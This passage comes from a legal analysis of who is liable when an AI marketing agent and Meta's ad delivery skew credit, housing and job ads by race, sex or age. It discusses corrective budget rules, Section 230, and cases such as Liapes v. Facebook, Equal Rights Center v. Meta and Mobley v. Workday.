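Under New Jersey law, the results would matter again, so a resident or the state could point to the gap between 6 and 11 cents and ask the company to justify it. The company's best defence might be that mailing an offer is not granting credit, and that anyone could apply online. No court appears to have decided whether that defence works for an advertising agent. If it failed, the small gain in applications would be a poor justification for the gap, especially if the company could have kept a minimum budget in every postcode.

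If the company had set that minimum at $800 and let the agent move the rest, it would have spent an average of 9 cents on each Black resident and just over 10 cents on everyone else. This would have removed most of the gap and reduced applications by 24 a month, or about 2.4%, to 968.

### When the correction is itself challenged

The minimum budget treats every postcode alike. Telling the agent to spend more on Black residents would be a more direct correction, but a white resident or a regulator could call that disparate treatment. In *Ames*, a 2025 employment case, the Supreme Court held that people from majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard when they claim discrimination. The CFPB cites that decision in its rule, along with the 2023 decision against race-conscious university admissions.

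Regulation B used to contain a comment telling lenders they could "affirmatively solicit or encourage" applications from traditionally disadvantaged groups. The CFPB deleted it as unnecessary, saying the substance had not changed because the new text already allows encouraging statements aimed at one group. But the new text only provides that such outreach is not discouragement. An industry group asked when marketing based on race would become disparate treatment, and the agency declined to give guidance.

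A white resident who received less mail would face the same obstacle as a Black resident in the earlier example, since neither has applied for anything. The risk increases if the correction affects the loan as well as the ad. If the agent sends a code for a lower interest rate only to Black residents, a white applicant who pays the full rate has received worse terms because of race and so has a much more conventional claim.

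Targeting majority-Black postcodes instead of Black individuals does not fully solve the problem, because the official comment treats proxies that help a group the same way as proxies that harm it. The CFPB allows lending programmes for particular areas, including majority-minority areas, if people of every race there can apply and the boundary is not a pretext. A lender that moves money into a neighbourhood because few people there have heard of its card has a better explanation than one that does so to reach a racial target. The two campaigns could have identical budgets, so the lender's records of why it moved the money would matter a great deal.

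Splitting a budget by race, as Imana and colleagues did in a test with voter records, uses the protected trait directly and is the hardest correction to defend for a loan ad. Meta's Variance Reduction System is less direct because the lender never sees Meta's estimates of race. But the lender could not cite the settlement as a defense, because it did not require the system for credit ads.

Measuring skew also carries some risk. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The CFPB did not forbid the practice, but said the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation. It also removed a reference to prospective applicants from the section that keeps certain self-tests confidential. State attorneys general objected because they fear that lenders will stop testing how they treat people who have not yet applied, since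 the results could be used against the lenders. The CFPB describes the change as technical.

The safest approach is probably to use race to measure the disparity and a race-neutral rule to correct it. The card company can use estimated race to detect that its agent has withdrawn from Black neighbourhoods, then set the same minimum advertising budget for every postcode in the city. Someone could still object that the company acted because of what the racial data showed, and the CFPB's concern about lenders balancing their results lends some support to that objection. But the Supreme Court prefers race-neutral remedies in housing cases, and a citywide minimum does not take an offer away from anyone because of race.

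## Whether the advertiser, the platform or the agent's maker is liable

The property manager asked for enquiries, the marketing agent chose how to get them, and Meta chose who saw the ad. If few Black residents hear about the forty apartments, the property company, the agent's maker and Meta can each truthfully say it never decided to exclude anyone. A resident who sues must still persuade a court that at least one of them is liable. No American court appears to have decided such a case about a marketing agent, so the best guides are lawsuits over ad platforms and hiring software.

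### Section 230 and the platform's own conduct

Meta's main protection is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that shields websites from lawsuits over what other people post on them. Many courts apply it when the defendant provides an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information at issue. If the landlord's headline said "no children", Meta could argue that the landlord provided the unlawful words.

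Delivery skew is harder to fit into Section 230, because the ad itself is lawful and the harm comes from who receives it. Plaintiffs argue that they are suing over Meta's own conduct. Meta replies that the plaintiffs are still treating it as the publisher of other companies' ads.

Courts often start with a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a website for people renting out spare rooms. The site made them state the sex, sexual orientation and family status they wanted in a tenant, then used the answers to decide which listings other users could see. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the site had helped to develop the unlawful content and so lost its immunity under Section 230. In 2023 the same court decided *Vargas v. Facebook*, a case about housing ads that advertisers had targeted by protected traits. According to the law firm Pillsbury,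 the court concluded that Facebook could be responsible as a co-developer of those ads. Pillsbury thought the decision made the limits of Section 230 less clear. Other courts do not have to follow the decision because it was unpublished, though they may find it persuasive.

### Liapes v. Facebook

Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old Facebook user without life insurance, sued the company under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which requires businesses to serve people equally. She alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 49. The trial judge dismissed the case, finding that Facebook's tools were neutral and that Section 230 protected the company. The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* in September 2023.

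The Unruh Act usually requires proof of intent, so Liapes could not win by showing only that fewer women saw the ads. But she had alleged that Facebook's tools used age and gender directly. Facebook required every advertiser to choose an age range and a gender setting. The default included all adults, but Facebook's training materials encouraged advertisers to narrow it. She also alleged that the delivery algorithm relied heavily on age and gender even when the advertiser had excluded nobody. The court held that such tools are not neutral, that a profit motive does not excuse them, and that skewed delivery can be evidence of intent. For similar reasons, it found that Facebook was more like a developer of the content than a passive host, and so had no immunity.

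These were allegations, which the court had to assume were true. A resident who missed the apartment ad would also find it difficult to make the same allegations. If Meta's software learned from clicks and page visits and never received anyone's race, the resident would have to show that Meta had intentionally used those clicks and visits as a proxy for race.

Critics thought the decision went much too far. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, Goldman (2023) objected that the court had disregarded how routinely insurers price life insurance by age and gender, and argued that the court's reasoning threatened every ad network. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) warned that some correlation between delivery and protected traits is probably inevitable, so the decision came close to making platforms liable without fault. The *Amicus Curiae Letter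 of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2023) urged the California Supreme Court to review the decision.

ICLE is right that some skew means little. If two ads each reach 100,000 people and their audiences differ by one percentage point, the gap has a Z score of about 4.5, far above the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though hardly anyone has lost anything. But the Court of Appeal allowed skew to support a claim that Facebook had used age and gender on purpose, and did not treat skew as a violation in itself. That is much narrower than liability without fault. No court appears to have ruled since on whether Liapes's allegations are true.

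### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

The closest case to delivery skew concerns the college ads that Imana and colleagues studied. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), filed in the District of Columbia on 11 February, alleges that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. The centre claims that this violates the District's Human Rights Act, which requires businesses open to the public to give everyone equal service. It also claims that Meta breaks consumer protection law by telling people that their ads are relevant to them while choosing those ads partly by race.

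The centre argues that Meta uses race, or proxies for it, and that even a neutral algorithm would be unlawful because of its effects. To support the first argument, it alleges that Meta's tracking code on the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam, recorded students' clicks about their ethnicity. If true, this would show that Meta received such information at least once, but not that Meta used it to deliver college ads.

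On 24 July 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied Meta's motion to dismiss the case (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

| Meta's defence | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| The centre had not identified consumers who could sue | Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District were a specific enough group |
| The Act's rule on discriminatory ads should apply, not its general rule on equal service | That rule covers ads that indicate a refusal to serve someone, and the centre was complaining about steering |
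| The centre had not shown intent or an unjustified effect | It had linked a particular practice, the delivery algorithm, to a disparity |
| Meta had not misled anyone | The centre had identified specific statements and did not have to prove that they misled a consumer |
| Section 230 gave Meta immunity | The alleged harm came from the steering and not from what the colleges' ads said |

Williams followed an earlier decision of the same court that Section 230 applies only when the harm originates in particular third-party content. It was therefore not enough for immunity that the platform would have had nothing to steer without the colleges' ads. This seems the better reading. If any connection to someone else's ad were enough, a platform could openly sort ads by race and still be immune.

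The case also avoids the renter's problem under the Fair Housing Act of having to show that missing an ad made an apartment unavailable. The Equal Rights Center treats personalised advertising itself as a service that Meta provides, so a Black user loses out by receiving a worse selection of ads, whether or not that user would have applied to a public college. Other states' laws may define services more narrowly.

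The ruling let the case proceed without deciding any facts. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would amount to a violation. Williams called the centre's claim "archetypal", but was describing the allegation as the centre had framed it, not Meta's actual conduct. Williams also said very little about whether Meta could justify a disparity, which may be the hardest question if the case goes to trial.

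Meta will probably argue that relevance justifies how it delivers ads. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, reports the company's position that it shows people the ads most relevant to them and that any discrepancies will even out at scale. Brody, who used to lead the legal team that developed the case, responds by citing a 1950 Supreme Court decision on segregated railways, which held that low average demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing service to an individual. The comparison is strong if Meta sorts people by race, but weaker if it responds to each person's own searches for a college.

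The order gave Meta until 14 August 2025 to answer the complaint and both sides until 2 September to propose a schedule. No later ruling appears to be public.

Courts elsewhere have drawn a similar line between content and conduct. Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the state's highest court held that Section 230 did not bar a claim that Instagram's design addicts young people, because the alleged harm came from the design, not the content. A month earlier, a federal judge in California dismissed a suit over fraudulent investment ads on Meta's platforms. According to Law360's *Suddeth et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*, the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped to create the ads. The two rulings are consistent because the content of the ads caused the investors' losses.

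Meta's immunity under Section 230 may shrink as it takes over more of the advertiser's work, because the law does not protect a company from claims over content that it is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. If Meta's business assistant writes a headline for a landlord's ad that discourages families with children, Meta can no longer argue that the landlord wrote the whole ad.

### The advertiser

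The property company is the easiest of the three to sue. It chose to advertise, it benefits from the results, and Section 230 does not cover its own ad. It cannot avoid liability just by blaming the agent. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act follows the ordinary rule that a company is liable for what its employees and agents do within their authority. The Court found no sign that Congress wanted a stricter rule that would make companies liable even for acts they had never authorised.

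That rule was written for people, but it should not help a company that uses software. If the manager connects a marketing agent to the company's account and tells it to maximise enquiries, a court would probably treat the agent's decisions as the company's own. Liability is a little less clear if the company hires an outside marketing firm that runs an agent without the company's knowledge, because the company could argue that the firm was an independent contractor and had gone beyond its instructions.

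Some states are barring the use of AI as a defence to discrimination claims. A Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 does this for employers, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Because the law concerns employers, it would not apply to the apartment ad.

A company that did not know its audience was skewed can still lose a disparate impact claim. Ignorance is a good defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, but a report showing the skew weakens it. Suppose Meta's standard report shows after two weeks that 80% of the people who saw the apartment ad were men. If the manager investigates and widens the campaign, the report is evidence of good faith. If the manager tells the agent to carry on because the clicks are cheap, the company can no longer say it did not know about the skew. As with the card issuer, that alone would probably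 not prove intent, but a jury might infer it if the manager ignored several such reports for no good reason.

Because Meta's reports do not include race, the manager could honestly be unaware of a racial skew. An audit would remove that excuse, which gives a cautious company a reason not to commission one. A May 2026 ruling in a case about hiring software somewhat reduces the risk of auditing. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge held that Workday, which makes human resources software, did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, partly because its lawyers had curated the data. An advertiser could likewise have its lawyers direct an audit, but it would usually have to give up this protection if it wanted to cite the results in its own defence. The protection also does not extend to Meta's ordinary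 campaign reports.

Contracts can change who pays. Fellows (2026), in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*, expects employers to remain targets even if courts also hold software vendors liable, and advises them to review their rights to audit a vendor and recover losses from it. A landlord could negotiate similar terms with the agent's maker, but a renter could still sue the landlord, who would then have to recover the money from the maker.

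### The agent's maker and Mobley v. Workday

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on someone else's behalf. Nobody can sue software, so the question is whether the company that made the marketing agent counts as the advertiser's legal agent. A case about job applications has gone furthest in treating a software maker as its customer's legal agent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday rather than the employers. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), a federal judge in California let his disparate impact claims proceed because the main federal job discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer.

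Judge Rita Lin reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday one of their traditional functions, rejecting applicants or moving them forward. In her view, the software took part in the decision rather than just applying the employers' criteria by rote, and it made no difference that a machine did the work instead of a person. Lin also considered a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool rejects graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it do not. Unless the vendor were liable as an agent, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination failed, however, because he had not alleged that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate.

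Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the theory rests on the text of the statutes and ordinary agency law, not on guidance from the current or any earlier administration, so it should survive both *Loper Bright* and the federal retreat from disparate impact. Control is the hardest part to establish, because a legal agent normally acts under the direction of the person it represents, and employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers keep the right to reconfigure the software, override it or end the contract, even if they seldom do so.

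A property manager has at least as much control over a marketing agent, since Meta's permission rules can require approval before the agent changes anything. But those rules also affect how much the agent decides on its own. The agent looks more like an ordinary tool if the manager approves every audience and picture, but the argument that its maker took part in the decision is much stronger if the agent moves the budget every hour without approval.

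The wording of the housing and credit laws limits how much of this carries over.

| Type of ad | Whom federal law covers | How well the Mobley theory fits |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Employers, their agents and employment agencies | Partly, because Workday allegedly rejected applicants while a marketing agent only finds them |
| Housing | Anyone who commits one of the forbidden acts | A plaintiff may not need it, but must still show that the maker committed such an act |
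| Credit | Creditors, including companies that regularly arrange credit | Poorly, because writing and placing ads is a long way from deciding or arranging a loan |

For job ads, the part of the law covering employment agencies, which find candidates for employers, may fit better. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency because he had not alleged that it found candidates for employers. A marketing agent that searches for likely applicants comes closer to that description, though no court appears to have considered the question.

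The Fair Housing Act's main ban is not limited to landlords, so a renter could sue the agent's maker directly for making a home unavailable or publishing a discriminatory ad. The maker would reply that it had no apartments to withhold and that Meta delivered the ads. The renter would have a stronger claim about the words or pictures the maker's product generated than about who saw them.

The company that sells the marketing agent may not have built the language model inside it. The seller is a more natural defendant than the model's developer, because the seller decides what the agent is told to maximise and which safeguards it has, and the developer may not know that anyone is using the model to advertise apartments.

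A maker might be liable even if its customer is not. On 22 June 2026 Lin held that under California's employment law an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers it serves are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Workday has not been able to challenge these rulings on appeal. In July Lin refused to let it appeal early to the Ninth Circuit on another question, whether federal age discrimination law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

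Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that its recruiting tools are not trained to use or identify protected traits. On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to stop the applicants from suing as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that each employer chooses and configures the features it uses, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of these applicants. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. The hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the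 software discriminated against anyone.

The maker of a marketing agent could raise similar defences, because every landlord writes a different brief, sets a different budget and advertises in a different city. A renter would need to separate the agent's effect from those choices and from Meta's delivery. This is possible with a full log and a test that changes one thing at a time, but it is expensive for one person.

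### How Europe assigns responsibility

European equality bodies have been more willing to hold the platform responsible. In 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and France's Defender of Rights both found against Meta over job ads, and neither finding depended on intent. Under European Union equality law, the defendant must disprove discrimination once the facts suggest it. The Dutch institute could therefore rule against Meta without first excluding differences in qualification, a step an American court might have required.

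Neither finding is binding. The Dutch institute issues opinions and the French body makes recommendations, so a complainant who wants damages or an enforceable order still has to go to court.

Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing people ads based on profiling that uses sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health, political opinions or sexual orientation. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so the ban does not cover the skew that the Dutch and French bodies objected to. The Act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their systems, including those for advertising, pose to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. That duty could cover skew by sex, but the European Commission enforces it and a person who missed an ad cannot easily rely on it.

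The ban could even hinder efforts to reduce discrimination. If a European version of Meta's Variance Reduction System relied on estimates of ethnic origin, it might count as showing ads on the basis of sensitive data.
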